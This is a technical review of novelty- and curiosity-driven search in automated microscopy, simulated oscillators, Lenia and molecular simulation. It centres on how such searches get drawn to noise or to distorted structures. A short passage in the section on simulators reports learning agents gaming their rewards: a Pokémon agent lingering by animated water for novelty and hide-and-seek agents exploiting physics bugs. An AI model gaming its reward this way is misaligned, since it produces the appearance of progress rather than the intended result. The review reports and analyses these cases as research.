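*Novelty-Driven Target-Space Discovery in Automated Electron and Scanning Probe Microscopy* (Pratiush, Barakati and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of choosing points over 300 steps on a stored ferroelectric dataset. All three used a surrogate model, a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts the result of a measurement and how uncertain that prediction is. Expected improvement picks the point with the largest expected gain over the best result so far. Maximum uncertainty picks the point where the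 prediction is most uncertain. The third method, BEACON, looks for results unlike those it has already collected.

The first two methods sampled widely for a few steps and then narrowed to small areas, most strongly with expected improvement. BEACON kept moving across the film. None of the methods used the coordinates of the points, so the clustering must have come from the image patches and the measured responses. Pratiush and colleagues explain that either the interesting behaviour might be concentrated in one area or the search might be trapped, and that the two possibilities "cannot be cleanly separated" during the run.

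Neither collapse is good evidence of attraction to noise. Expected improvement is meant to return to areas with high values, so it normally clusters. Maximum uncertainty is closer to curiosity, but the model's uncertainty falls with repeated measurement even when the results keep scattering. If the model starts with a variance of 1 at a given point and each reading has a noise variance of 1, the remaining variance after n readings is 1/(1 + n). That is 0.5 after one reading and 0.1 after nine, although the tenth reading will scatter as much as the first. A noisy point therefore becomes less likely to be chosen again, provided that the model has the right noise level. In this study, the software retrained the model after each measurement, so noisy results could still have affected where it was uncertain.

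Spreading out measurements did not always lead to more discoveries either. On the ferroelectric film, BEACON covered the range of possible responses sooner, but the other two methods ended up with similar coverage. On a second stored dataset, of metal oxide nanoparticles under an electron microscope, all three covered the range of responses about equally well, even though expected improvement had concentrated its measurements in two small areas.

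In a live electron-microscope run of 100 steps, BEACON again covered more types of image patch. But the image was available before the run began, so a search could cover more types without measuring anything new.

### How BEACON treats noise

Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson (2024), in *BEACON*, designed the original method for noisy and expensive experiments. At each step, the software fits a surrogate model to the data and draws from it one random function g that is consistent with the results so far. It then gives each candidate x the score

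(1/k) Σ |g(x) − μ(xᵢ)|

The sum runs over the k earlier results closest to g(x), and μ(xᵢ) is the model's smoothed estimate of the result at point xᵢ. For experiments with several outcomes, a suitable distance replaces the absolute difference. The software measures the candidate with the highest score.

The smoothing matters because noise can make similar results look far apart. Suppose two neighbouring points both have a true response of 5 but give readings of 1 and 9. The model might predict 5 for a third point between them. That prediction is 4 units from each raw reading, so if the software compares it with those readings, it looks new and the search returns to the noisy area. The smoothed values are both close to 5, so the prediction looks familiar when the software uses them instead.

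Tang and colleagues tested this on a standard mathematical function with four inputs, using four levels of noise. The version with smoothing found more distinct outcomes than the version with raw readings at every level, and the gap widened as the noise increased. However, Tang and colleagues warn that a model of this kind can also smooth over a real but abrupt change, and that no search guided by one can reliably find a rare behaviour if the nearby data show no sign of it.

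The microscope version does not seem to have the same protection. In its published formula, Pratiush and colleagues compare each prediction only with the raw responses in an "elite set" of the highest-ranked measurements so far.

This could make weak signals look permanently new. If the elite responses lie between 8 and 10, a point with a predicted response of 1 is at least 7 units away. Measuring that point would not make the next weak one look less novel, because a result of 1 would never enter the elite set. The actual searches spread widely, so this effect did not dominate them. The paper's step-by-step description measures distance differently, using the network's compressed description of the patches, so the software may not follow the formula exactly. The paper does not test any version with added noise.

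### Combining novelty with a goal

In *PATHFINDER*, Barakati, Slautin and colleagues (2026) describe software that calculates novelty from the image alone and uses the slow measurements for a second score, the strength of the response. It then chooses points that should improve the trade-off between the two scores. Noise in the slow measurements can't raise the novelty score, although a scratch or other flaw in the image could.

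The live experiment on a lead titanate film started from 10 random points and chose 50 more. The team compared a fixed novelty score, which measures how unusual a patch is in the whole image, with one that compares each patch only with those already measured. The second score covered more patch types because each measurement made similar patches less novel. With the fixed score, a strange-looking area still scores high after the microscope has measured it.

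Noise can inflate the second score, which is the absolute value of a fitted number that describes how non-linear the response is. Taking the absolute value turns negative errors into positive ones, so if the true number is zero and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the score still averages about 0.8. At points with twice the noise, it would average 1.6, so a region with no real non-linear response could score higher the noisier it was. The surrogate model might learn this pattern and send the microscope there. Barakati and colleagues mention that noise can divert a search and suggest that people should be able to intervene, but they do not test how their method behaves when the noise varies across the film.

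### Why a live test is difficult

With stored data, researchers know the loop at every point and can calculate how much each search has learned. On a live film, they know only the loops they have measured. The voltage used to measure a loop can also permanently change the film, so each search needs its own area, and any difference between searches could come from differences in the film.

Chowdhury and colleagues came closest to a live test. They ran their filtered curious search on three areas of a new film and random sampling on three others. The filtered search concentrated near domain walls, and its weakest loops were much less degraded than those from random sampling. But a filter that skips poor signals would tend to produce this result whether or not curiosity was drawn to them. An expert also adjusted the filter's threshold during the runs. The comparison did not include the unfiltered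 curious search, which had sought out the noise in the stored data.

A direct test would be to run that unfiltered search on several areas and remeasure some of the points it ranked highest to estimate the noise floor. Even then, the results would be hard to interpret on a ferroelectric film, because the first measurement may have changed the film at those points.

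## What do curious searches of simulated systems collect?

Curious searches collect the kinds of results that cover the widest range in the descriptions they use, and disordered results can cover a wide range. A curious search of simulated oscillators drifted towards disordered behaviour, which helped because disorder was rare in that system. In Lenia, a simulated world of moving patterns, the same kind of search could favour compact shapes or sprawling textures, depending on how the software described them.

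Both groups of studies used goal exploration, not prediction-error curiosity. These studies are easier to check than the microscope experiments because a simulation doesn't wear out and researchers can repeat a run exactly.

### A search that drifted towards disorder

Falk, Roach and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-driven search for novel non-equilibrium behaviors*, searched versions of the Kuramoto model, a standard model of how rhythmic units fall into step. Each oscillator goes round and round a cycle, and its position θ changes at the rate

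dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + (K/N) Σ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural speed, N is the number of oscillators, and the sum runs over all of them. The coupling K pulls each oscillator towards the others. They drift independently when K is small and synchronise when it is large. For a very large group with the team's settings, this change happens at about K = 0.16.

The search started with 200 runs at random values of K between 0 and 2. The software summarised each run as a 7 × 7 grid showing how many oscillators were in each of seven bins in each of seven snapshots. An autoencoder, which is a neural network trained to rebuild its input from a few numbers, then compressed each grid to two numbers, which gave the run's position on a two-dimensional map.

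To choose the next run, the software picked a random target inside the smallest rectangle that enclosed all the results on the map. It found the earlier run closest to that target, changed its K by a small random amount, and ran the simulation again. It retrained the autoencoder every 100 runs and stopped after 1,600 runs.

With 33 oscillators, the search sampled low values of K more and more often. The team classed runs with K below 0.13 as disordered. Those values make up 6.5% of the range, so only about 104 of 1,600 random runs would be disordered. The team's ideal was an equal split between disordered, intermediate and synchronised runs, or about 533 of each. The curious search came closer to this split than random sampling did.

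### Why disorder takes up room

When the oscillators are tightly synchronised, nearly all of them fall into the middle bin, so these runs all produce almost the same grid. But 33 oscillators can spread over seven bins in about 3.3 million ways in a single snapshot, so disordered runs rarely look alike. An autoencoder has to keep different grids apart to rebuild them, so it spreads the disordered runs across the map.

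Each kind of behaviour's share of the targets then depends on its area, not on how common it is. Suppose a disordered run is the closest earlier run to 60% of the points in the rectangle. About 60% of new runs will start from the settings of a disordered run, even if only 6.5% of the random runs were disordered.

Some of this variety was noise. In the 33-oscillator model, the software drew new natural speeds and starting positions for every run, so two runs with the same K could give different results. Noisy results can enlarge the rectangle and attract a larger share of future targets. This effect is weaker than the noisy-TV problem. In the example, the search would still make 40% of its runs elsewhere, whereas a system that maximised prediction error would return to the noise every time.

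The drift was useful here because random sampling produced too little disorder. In a system that is disordered at most settings, the same drift would make the imbalance worse.

Falk and colleagues also tried simpler ways of compressing the grids. The best was a random projection, which adds up the 49 numbers in the grid using fixed random weights. It came closer to the equal split than the methods that the software kept retraining. The team calls this surprising and suggests that the raw data already separated the behaviours well. The grid probably helped, because it ignored which oscillator was which and where the group as a whole was in its cycle. The result concerns balance between known behaviours, so it doesn't show that random projections are better at finding new ones.

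### An unknown state that was not disordered

The second model had 32 identical oscillators in two equal groups. At a few settings, one group synchronises while the other doesn't, which physicists call a chimera state. According to earlier theory, these states occupy less than 4% of the range the team searched, yet the search concentrated its runs there. Noise can't explain this, because every run used the same starting positions and natural speeds, so repeating a run would give the same result.

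The third model had 30 oscillators in three groups. Its ten adjustable parameters were nine couplings within and between groups and an offset that shifts the position towards which the oscillators pull one another. Across 4,000 runs, the search found most of the behaviours known from simpler models and one that the team had not seen before and named the "chiral breather". In this behaviour, two groups move together while the third, whose oscillators are also in sync with one another, moves at a different pace.

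This state is highly ordered. The usual measure of synchrony is 1 when all the oscillators are at the same position and 0 when they are evenly spread. With 20 oscillators at one position and 10 at another, the measure swings between 1 and 1/3 as the group of 10 falls behind and catches up, while the synchrony within each group stays at 1.

The team then explained the state with a simpler model of two groups. Let K₁₁ and K₂₂ be the couplings within the groups, K the coupling between them in both directions, and α the offset. If each group stays synchronised, the gap ψ between them changes at the rate

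dψ/dt = −(K₁₁ − K₂₂) sin α − 2K cos α sin ψ

The second term is at most 2K cos α in size. If the first term is larger, the gap never stops changing and the state keeps breathing. Otherwise, the groups settle at a fixed distance. The calculation assumes infinitely many oscillators, but simulations with 32 also switched between the two behaviours as predicted.

This is stronger evidence of discovery than the team's general measure of diversity for the same model. That measure divides a four-dimensional map into 80 intervals along each dimension and counts the cells that contain at least one run. With about 41 million cells and 4,000 runs, even slightly different runs usually count as different behaviours. All the curious searches beat random sampling on this measure, but a search could also do that by collecting thousands of disordered runs that differ only in detail.

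### Blind spots, and help from a person

Falk and colleagues explain that their search works poorly where small changes to the settings don't change the system's behaviour, because it then wanders at random until it crosses a boundary into a different behaviour. What it finds depends heavily on the first random runs, and the problem gets worse with more settings. They expect the search to do better in "messier" systems, where one behaviour contains hints of another that the search can follow.

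One suggested extension is to select runs that the compression method reconstructs badly. This would bring the search closer to prediction-error curiosity. Random detail is hard to rebuild from a few numbers, so the extension might also bring back the noisy-TV problem.

Their other remedy relies on human judgement. In a model with 100 oscillators in ten groups, the first search mostly found interesting behaviour in only one group at a time. The team no longer considered this new. They sorted the results into 15 clusters, looked at an example from each and gave each cluster an acceptance probability. Synchronised or nearly synchronised clusters got 0, clusters with one interesting group got 0.5, and those with several got 1. A second search then ran until it had collected 3,200 accepted results.

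The second search found many behaviours involving several groups, and the team describes at least five of its examples as chaotic. So the people guiding this search moved it towards disorder because they were bored with order, though they could just as easily have given the chaotic clusters a probability of 0.

The filter has two drawbacks that would matter more in a laboratory. The software has to run an experiment before it can reject the result. It also assigns each new result to one of the old clusters, so it could discard a completely new behaviour that fell into the synchronised cluster.

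### Animals and textures in Lenia

Lenia is a continuous version of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to their neighbours. Each cell has an activity between 0 and 1. At every step, the software takes a weighted average u of the activity around the cell and changes the cell's own activity in proportion to

2e^(−(u − μ)²/2σ²) − 1

This is positive when u is close to μ and negative when it is far away, so a cell becomes more active only in the right surroundings. Some patterns die out or fill the grid completely. Others form compact shapes that hold together and often move, which researchers call "animals". The remaining patterns, or non-animals, usually spread over the whole grid. They can be chaotic or form regular stripes and spirals.

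Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer (2019), in *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems*, searched Lenia with nearly the same loop. Each search had 5,000 runs, of which the first 1,000 were random, and the team repeated it ten times. The searches differed in how they described the final pattern:

- **Hand-defined:** five measurements, including total activity, the number of active cells and how asymmetrical the pattern is.
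- **Pretrained:** an autoencoder trained beforehand on 558 patterns, half of them animals that an expert had found.
- **Learned during the search:** an autoencoder trained only on the search's own results.
- **Random:** an autoencoder with random weights and no training.

The two trained autoencoders led to the highest proportion of animals and the widest variety of them. The hand-defined measurements gave the next-highest proportion, followed by the random autoencoder and random sampling. The variety of non-animals was equal for the trained autoencoders and the hand-defined measurements.

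Reinke and colleagues attribute the difference to blurring. Autoencoders of this kind capture a picture's overall form but lose sharp details. Animals often differ in form, so they spread out on the learned map. Non-animals tend to fill the grid and differ in fine detail, so they look more alike after blurring. On the hand-defined map, animals occupied a few neighbouring clusters while non-animals covered large areas, so more of the targets fell among non-animals.

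The random autoencoder did no better than random sampling, unlike the random methods in the oscillator study. A likely reason is that the oscillator software had already reduced each run to 49 well-chosen numbers, whereas the Lenia network received a picture of 65,536 cells.

A starting grid filled at random, cell by cell, looked like static and usually grew into a pattern covering the whole grid, so the team used small neural networks to draw more structured starting patterns. Without this step, most of the patterns found would probably have been non-animals, whatever description the search used.

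### Several kinds of diversity at once

Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020), in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, ran searches with five fixed descriptions and measured the variety of each search's results under all five. Each search scored well for variety under its own description and poorly under the others. In the clearest failure, a search using a description meant to capture texture in general found only vertical stripes, though at many different spacings.

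They then replaced the single autoencoder with a growing tree of them. The tree starts with one autoencoder, and when its error stops falling, the software divides its patterns into two groups and trains a new autoencoder for each. After 11 splits, there are 12 autoencoders at the ends of the branches. The search first picks one of these at random and then picks a target on its map, so a type of pattern can't get most of the targets just because it covers a large area of one map.

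| Description used by the search | Animals | Non-animals |
|---|---|---|
| Five hand-defined measurements | Less variety than with a trained autoencoder | As much variety as with a trained autoencoder |
| One trained autoencoder | High variety | Equal to hand-defined in the first study, poor in the second |
| Tree of autoencoders | More variety than random sampling | More variety than random sampling |
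| Tree with user preferences | Higher still if the user prefers animals | Higher still if the user prefers non-animals |

The two studies disagree about the variety of non-animals that a search with a single autoencoder finds, possibly because they measured variety differently. Reinke and colleagues counted different patterns partly with another autoencoder, which would also have blurred fine textures. Etcheverry and colleagues chose the measure that agreed best with a human evaluator's judgement of variety, with 92% agreement for non-animals. The searches also differed in other ways, such as how they chose targets.

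The user preferences in the last row came from a program that imitated a person who liked either animals or non-animals. It gave about six scores after each of the 11 splits, roughly 66 in total. A real person could give that many scores in a few minutes, so this kind of guidance is practical even when experiments are slow.

The tree could still have trouble with noise in other systems, though Lenia has none because its rules are deterministic. The tree splits a group of patterns when the autoencoder's error stops falling, which also happens once the autoencoder has learned all it can about a group of noisy patterns. Noisy patterns could therefore get extra branches and a larger share of the targets. The software also requires a minimum number of patterns and training steps before a split, but a large group of noisy patterns would meet both conditions.

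### Newer searches reward stability

Some later Lenia studies design the search to favour compact patterns. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) penalises patterns that explode or collapse, outcomes it describes as very common. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) uses a version of Lenia that conserves total activity, so a pattern can't vanish or keep gaining activity. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) instead combines several intrinsic objectives.

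In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to add or remove activity while the simulation runs. At the start of each run, the software sets a target for total activity and a penalty for each intervention. The agent also loses reward for missing the target. A pattern that sustains itself at the target level is therefore ideal, and the reward can be calculated without defining an animal.

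The team tested each final pattern by leaving it alone for 5,000 steps. A pattern passed if some activity remained but filled less than 10% of the grid's capacity. The agent produced passing patterns more often than simple hand-written strategies did. However, the team trained it on 85 rules chosen because they support a variety of compact patterns, so people had already removed many of the settings where disorder would dominate.

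### When the simulator itself is the novelty

A search can also get reward from a feature of the simulator that is unrelated to the system under study. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of machine-learning systems that surprised their developers. In one, Peter Whidden rewarded an agent playing Pokémon Red for reaching screens unlike those it had stored. The agent left the first room and then stayed near animated water, flowers and walking characters, whose combinations kept producing new screens. Whidden fixed this by requiring a bigger difference before a screen counted as new, but that would also hide small changes that mattered.

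Another account comes closer to a physical discovery. Sumeet Batra's team searched for varied ways a simulated humanoid could move, classified by the share of time each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that zero contact was impossible. But when the team removed a rule that ended the run if the robot fell, the robot dropped to the ground and slid along on its hips with its feet in the air. This may be a real way to move, or it may depend on how the simulator handles friction.

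The collection also describes agents that broke a physics simulator outright, for example by pushing ramps through walls. Those agents were playing hide-and-seek for a competitive reward, and none of the accounts involves a numerical error that satisfied a reward for novelty. A simple equation shows how that could happen, though. Suppose that a population x grows according to

dx/dt = rx(1 − x)

Starting from 0.1, the true solution of dx/dt = rx(1 − x) rises smoothly to 1 for any positive r. A basic simulation moves forward in steps of length h, adding hrx(1 − x) to x each time. With h = 0.1 and r = 5, it also rises smoothly to 1. With r = 30, it gives 0.37, 1.07, 0.85, 1.24, 0.36 and so on. Apart from a change of scale, this is the chaotic rule x → 4x(1 − x). A curious search that could choose r would keep finding surprises produced by the simulation method rather than the equation.

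A finer time step exposes this error. With h = 0.01 and r = 30, the simulation rises smoothly again. If the chaos were real, a finer step would still change the exact values, but the system would remain chaotic and its long-run averages would stay about the same.

Smaller time steps can't correct a wrong equation. If the humanoid's simulator has too little friction, it will only calculate the wrong slide more precisely. A second simulator with independently written code could reveal the mistake, unless it uses the same simplified friction model. Such checks make less sense in Lenia, because the time step is one of the settings that define each world, and the simulation doesn't model an outside system.

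An apparently impossible result can also be correct. Dharna and colleagues recount how Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled simulated quantum optics experiments to find complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. Krenn calculated that the available parts could produce at most nine dimensions of entanglement, but the program found a design with ten. After several days of discussion, Krenn and an adviser realised that the design used a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn had not known about. The work led to further predictions, and other groups have since confirmed some of them in the laboratory.

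## Would a curious search fixate on unstable compounds?

A curious search could fixate on unstable compounds, but the evidence so far comes from computer models. In simulations of moving atoms, a strong push towards uncertainty produces strained or impossible arrangements, while a weaker push can find stable arrangements that ordinary simulations miss. Curiosity-driven software has also designed higher-scoring molecules than software without curiosity, but the researchers did not check whether those molecules were stable.

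### Two reasons to expect it

Unstable compounds are rare in the data that chemists use to train models, so the models will probably predict them badly. They also break down, sometimes by several routes, so measurements of them will probably vary from run to run. Either effect would raise a reward based on prediction error.

There is good evidence for the first effect. Nair and Foppa (2026), in *A critical examination of active learning workflows in materials science*, note that researchers in many studies prefer candidate materials that are stable or nearly so. They also describe work by Bartel and colleagues, whose models accurately predicted the energy released when a material forms but were poor at telling stable materials from unstable ones, especially in families with little data. *Enhanced Representation-Based Sampling for the Efficient Generation of Data Sets* reports a similar weakness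 in general-purpose models of the forces between atoms, which perform inconsistently when atoms are far from their resting positions, probably because most of their training data show atoms settling into place.

These errors are reducible, so the reward for studying each unstable compound should fall as the model learns about it. But there are many unstable compounds, and if studying one barely improves the model's predictions for the next, a curious search could keep moving from one to another until its budget ran out. Over a few hundred experiments, the result could look much like a noisy TV, though it would not be one in the strict sense.

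The second effect is weaker than it sounds. Each molecule may break down by a random route, but even a fraction of a milligram contains about 10¹⁸ molecules, so the share taking each route varies by only roughly one part in a billion. Repeated runs should give almost identical mixtures, unless a chance event spreads through the whole sample, as in a crazy clock reaction.

Most of the variation would instead come from conditions such as temperature, moisture and delay. Suppose that half of a compound decomposes every 10 minutes. A robot that measures it after 5 minutes will find 71% left, and after 15 minutes only 35%. A stable compound would give the same reading both times. If the software records the delay, it can learn the rate of decay. Otherwise, the variation caused by the delay will look like noise.

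### Curious agents that design molecules

Thiede, Krenn and colleagues (2020), in *Curiosity in exploring chemical space*, were the first to use curiosity for molecular design. Their agent builds a molecule by writing a string of up to 35 symbols, one at a time. Every string in this notation describes a valid molecule, but the molecule may not be stable in a flask.

Curious game agents usually predict what they will see next. That would be pointless here, because the next string is just the current one with a symbol added. Thiede and colleagues instead trained a second neural network to predict the property that the agent was trying to improve. In one version, the reward was

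r = r_outside + α|p̂ − p|

Here r_outside is the reward for the property itself, p̂ is the predicted property, p is its actual value, and α sets the weight of curiosity. The team divided both parts of the reward by their running averages to keep them on a similar scale. They also tried a novelty score that rewarded the agent for making molecules unlike its recent ones.

The first of the three targets was a drug-likeness score, which compares eight properties of a molecule with those of 771 approved oral drugs. The second was penalised logP, which is higher for molecules that dissolve more readily in oil than in water and are easy to synthesise, and lower for those with rings. The third was similarity to the painkiller celecoxib. The table shows the score of the best molecule, averaged over three runs.

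| Target | No curiosity | Prediction-error curiosity | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-likeness | 0.889 | 0.918 | 0.883 |
| Penalised logP | 9.580 | 10.364 | 9.580 |
| Similarity to celecoxib | 0.186 | 0.239 | 0.224 |

The curious search did best on all three, always with the largest curiosity weight the team tried (α = 1). The comparison is somewhat biased in its favor, because these results are the best of many curious settings and each average covers only three runs.

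In the logP task, the outside score, not curiosity, made an odd molecule the goal, though curiosity helped agents reach it. The highest-scoring molecule known is a chain of sulphur atoms, which nobody would want as a drug. Every agent got stuck on a carbon chain until the team supplied a sulphur atom to start from, and then only two agents, both curious, found the sulphur chain.

The paper shows the best molecules from curious and ordinary agents. It warns that these molecules may look strange to organic chemists, because the team did not filter out those that were unstable or hard to make. It doesn't count the unstable ones, so we can't tell whether curiosity produced more of them.

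This was also a weak test of the argument about unstable compounds. The properties came from fixed calculations, so the same molecule always got the same score. With no irreducible noise, only errors in the predicting network could trap the agent. None of the three scores measures whether a molecule would decompose, so instability alone did not make a molecule harder to predict.

Even without noise, a reward can persist if the network doesn't learn. In one version, the team stored all the molecules but trained the network only twice, after 200 and 500 rounds. Its errors didn't change between updates, so an agent could repeatedly collect the same reward for one badly predicted molecule. This version did worse than one that updated the network continually, and the team thinks the infrequent training was probably the cause. With continual updates, though, the network might forget older molecules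 and start rewarding them again.

Thiede and colleagues also tested "greedy curiosity", which removes the curiosity reward from molecules that score below their batch's average. On the celecoxib task it reached 0.237, close to the best result, but it was not among the best settings for the other two tasks. It would discourage unstable molecules only if they also scored badly on the target property.

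A later paper, *Curiosity as a Self-Supervised Method to Improve Exploration* (Chadi, 2024), calculates curiosity from the similarity between a molecule made by one generator and a molecule made by a copy of that generator, rather than from prediction error. A compound therefore earns no extra reward for having badly predicted properties.

### How a push towards uncertainty strains molecules

Simulations of moving atoms provide a more direct test, because researchers can calculate how much energy strain adds. A machine-learned force model predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each one, using a small fraction of the computation a quantum calculation needs. To improve the model, researchers run a simulation until its predictions become uncertain, do a quantum calculation for that arrangement, and retrain the model on the result.

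Researchers often estimate a model's uncertainty by training several versions of it and measuring how much they disagree. Simulations can then be steered toward disagreement before anyone knows the true error, which prediction-error curiosity can't do. But this method has a similar weakness, since the versions tend to disagree most about arrangements of atoms unlike their training data, including many that would never occur.

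van der Oord, Sachs and colleagues (2022), in *Hyperactive Learning for Data-Driven Interatomic Potentials*, add a push towards uncertainty by running the simulation on an altered energy:

E_HAL = E − τσ

E is the predicted energy, σ is its uncertainty, and τ is the strength of the push. Atoms tend to move towards lower energy, so subtracting the uncertainty from the energy draws them towards arrangements where the model's predictions are more uncertain.

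To see how this can go wrong, suppose that stretching a bond by x adds ½kx² to the energy, where k is the bond's stiffness, and adds cx² to the uncertainty. The altered energy is then (k/2 − τc)x². If τ is smaller than k/(2c), the bond is looser than normal but still holds. If τ is larger, the altered energy falls as the bond stretches, and the simulation pulls the molecule apart.

Van der Oord and colleagues found a similarly abrupt limit with a short polymer, polyethylene glycol. They measured the strength of the push as its average force relative to the model's own forces. At strengths up to 0.20, 80 rounds of training produced a model that kept the molecule intact for at least a million steps in each of 100 test runs. At 0.20, this took about a tenth as many exploratory steps as it did with no push. At 0.25, the search wasted calculations on impossible, very high-energy arrangements of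 the molecule, and training on them made the model unstable.

Uncertain arrangements are not always unstable, though. With a slightly longer version of the polymer, the push led to shapes in which hydrogen bonds hold parts of the molecule together. These shapes are low in energy, and therefore stable, but they are rare because only the two ends of the molecule can form such bonds. A model trained on ordinary simulations at 500 K, which contained few or no such shapes, had an energy error of 49 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) on ordinary test arrangements and 311 meV on the ones produced by the push.

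### Holding the push back

The simplest brake is to cap the energy that uncertainty can contribute. Kulichenko, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-driven dynamics for active learning of interatomic potentials*, use a correction that can be written as

E_bias = −A(1 − e^(−ρ²/2B²))

Here ρ measures the disagreement between eight networks, adjusted for the number of atoms, and B sets how much disagreement is needed for a strong effect. The correction never lowers the energy by more than A. For the amino acid glycine, the team started with A = 15.4 kcal/mol (kilocalories per mole) and B = 0.12. The correction is about −0.3 kcal/mol near the molecule's resting shape, where ρ is about 0.024, and −15.2 kcal/mol at ρ = 0.35, where the simulation stops for a quantum calculation. A distortion that raises the energy by 100 kcal/mol without the correction would still raise it sharply with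 the correction.

The cap works only if the model predicts the energy of an arrangement correctly. An untrained model might give an impossible arrangement a low energy, so the team left the correction off for the first 14 rounds, while the model learned from ordinary simulations. Choosing B also requires care, because too small a value produces huge forces that completely disrupt the motion.

With these limits, the method reached unfamiliar arrangements without distorting everything else. In acetylacetone, a hydrogen atom can jump between two oxygen atoms. In half a nanosecond of ordinary simulation, it made no jumps at 350 K and 48 at 620 K. With the push, it made 90 at 350 K. Heating increased the typical variation in the length of some carbon-hydrogen bonds from 0.03 to 0.04 ångström (ten-billionths of a metre), while the push left it at 0.03. The team suggests that the model's training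 data already covered stretched bonds but had few examples of a hydrogen midway between two oxygens, so the model's uncertainty was higher for that arrangement.

Zaverkin, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-biased molecular dynamics for learning uniformly accurate interatomic potentials*, focus on stopping a simulation before it reaches physically impossible arrangements of atoms. The simulation stops when the model's uncertainty reaches a threshold, but models often underestimate their own errors, so it can stop too late. The team compares the model's uncertainty with its actual errors on a few known arrangements, then scales the uncertainty up so that it underestimates the error at most 5% of the time. That guarantee applies only to arrangements like the known ones, so it is weakest for the unfamiliar arrangements the simulation is steered toward.

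Their tests on alanine dipeptide, a small molecule that can fold into two stable shapes, suggest that the search was drawn to strained structures. When the push acted on every atom, the simulation moved quickly through different levels of uncertainty but changed shape slowly. When the team stopped pushing the hydrogen atoms, the molecule changed shape about three times as fast, and the final energy error fell from 5.1 to 2.0 meV per atom. Distorting the light hydrogen atoms probably raised the uncertainty easily but taught the model little about how the molecule folds.

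Heating the molecule to 1,200 K without any push gave an even lower error of 1.5 meV per atom. However, the test data also came from a simulation at 1,200 K, which favours that approach. That much heat can also destroy a molecule if the model allows bonds to break.

### Weighing uncertainty against energy

Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, do without a moving simulation. Their software shifts the atoms directly to increase

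e^(−E/kT) σ_F²

where σ_F² is the disagreement about the forces and kT sets how much energy the search tolerates. The first factor makes high-energy arrangements less attractive. For ammonia, the team set kT to 20 kcal/mol. An arrangement at 100 kcal/mol then needs about 150 times the disagreement of one at zero to get the same score.

After two rounds of retraining with this method, 83% of test simulations of ammonia stayed physically sensible, compared with 63% for a model trained on randomly distorted molecules. Random distortion doesn't avoid strain either, since in a simpler test with two variables it produced arrangements with typically ten times the energy of those this method produced.

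But the energy factor only slows the search's move towards strained arrangements. Once the model had learned the low-energy arrangements of ammonia, most of the remaining uncertainty was about higher-energy ones, and the search chose arrangements with more and more energy in later rounds.

The alanine dipeptide results show a problem with filtering out arrangements after the search has chosen them. Some of the chosen arrangements, including some above 200 kcal/mol, had such high energies that they interfered with training, so the team discarded them. The model never learned that region and stayed uncertain about it. The team reasonably argues that this hardly matters, because a normal simulation would never go there. But a search that rewarded uncertainty without the energy factor could keep returning to the region, because discarding the results would keep the reward from falling. The region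 would then act much like a noisy TV, even though the model could have learned it.

### Do distorted structures still cause trouble?

*Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews more than seventy studies and finds that active learning greatly reduces the quantum calculations needed, often by a factor of ten or more. It also warns that choosing structures only for how much the model might learn from them can favour extreme or distorted ones, and that random selection has done better in at least one case.

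Searching for variety can have the same effect, even without a reward for uncertainty. Wang, Rao and Zhu (2026), in *Dataset-aware entropy-maximized active learning for machine-learned interatomic potentials*, chose structures to make the training set as varied as possible. With 800 structures, the energy error on similar structures was 2.9 to 10.1 times lower than with random simulation snapshots. On a separate test set, predictions of forces and stresses were at least as accurate for silicon and salt but less accurate for carbon, probably because the carbon training set contained too many distorted structures, while the test set mostly contained structures close to their resting state. This is a serious problem only if the model's users also care mainly about structures close to their resting state.

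In *Stein Kernelized Molecular Dynamics for Active Learning of Interatomic Potentials*, Zou, Birks and colleagues (2026) try to sample varied but realistic structures. They simulate several copies of a molecule that repel one another when they become too similar, while the predicted forces pull all of them towards low energy. With unlimited copies and time, each structure would appear as often as it does in a normal simulation at the same temperature. The method matched or beat the alternatives in tests on a simple energy landscape, alanine dipeptide and a silicon surface.

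An energy limit can also help to correct a model that is wrong about stability. Chepkasov and colleagues describe work by Kang and colleagues, whose models had very small average errors on 112 materials but got rare events qualitatively wrong in about 9% of them. The models missed a real stable arrangement in one material and predicted a false one in another. Kang and colleagues then favoured uncertain structures but penalised those with impossibly high predicted energies, and 300 to 330 further quantum calculations fixed both mistakes. The penalty would not have excluded the false arrangement, because the model predicted a low energy for it, so a quantum calculation was needed to expose the error.

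### What would stop the search on a real bench?

All of these searches ran on computers, so none is an example of a laboratory fixating on unstable compounds. Ordinary limits would usually stop a laboratory search before it did so. A robot can combine only the reagents people have loaded onto it. Twenty reagents give 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, far fewer than the number of possible 35-symbol molecules. Many searches also choose from a fixed list of candidates, and Nair and Foppa recommend checking that each candidate is physically sensible and practical to test.

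Such limits leave fewer unfamiliar compounds to test, but a single permitted compound that decomposes during an unrecorded delay could still act as a noisy TV. Capping the number of repeats would prevent this, though the system might then move on to another compound with the same problem.

A stability filter is a more direct safeguard. It predicts whether each candidate compound will be stable and skips those that probably won't be. But if the filter is a model trained mostly on known compounds, it will make most of its mistakes on the unfamiliar ones that a curious search favors.

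Stability is hard to predict because it depends on small differences in energy. A material is stable, in the usual thermodynamic sense, if no mixture of other materials with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Suppose a material's energy is 0.05 electronvolts per atom below that of the lowest-energy alternative, and the model's errors in this difference follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model will then wrongly call the material unstable about 31% of the time.

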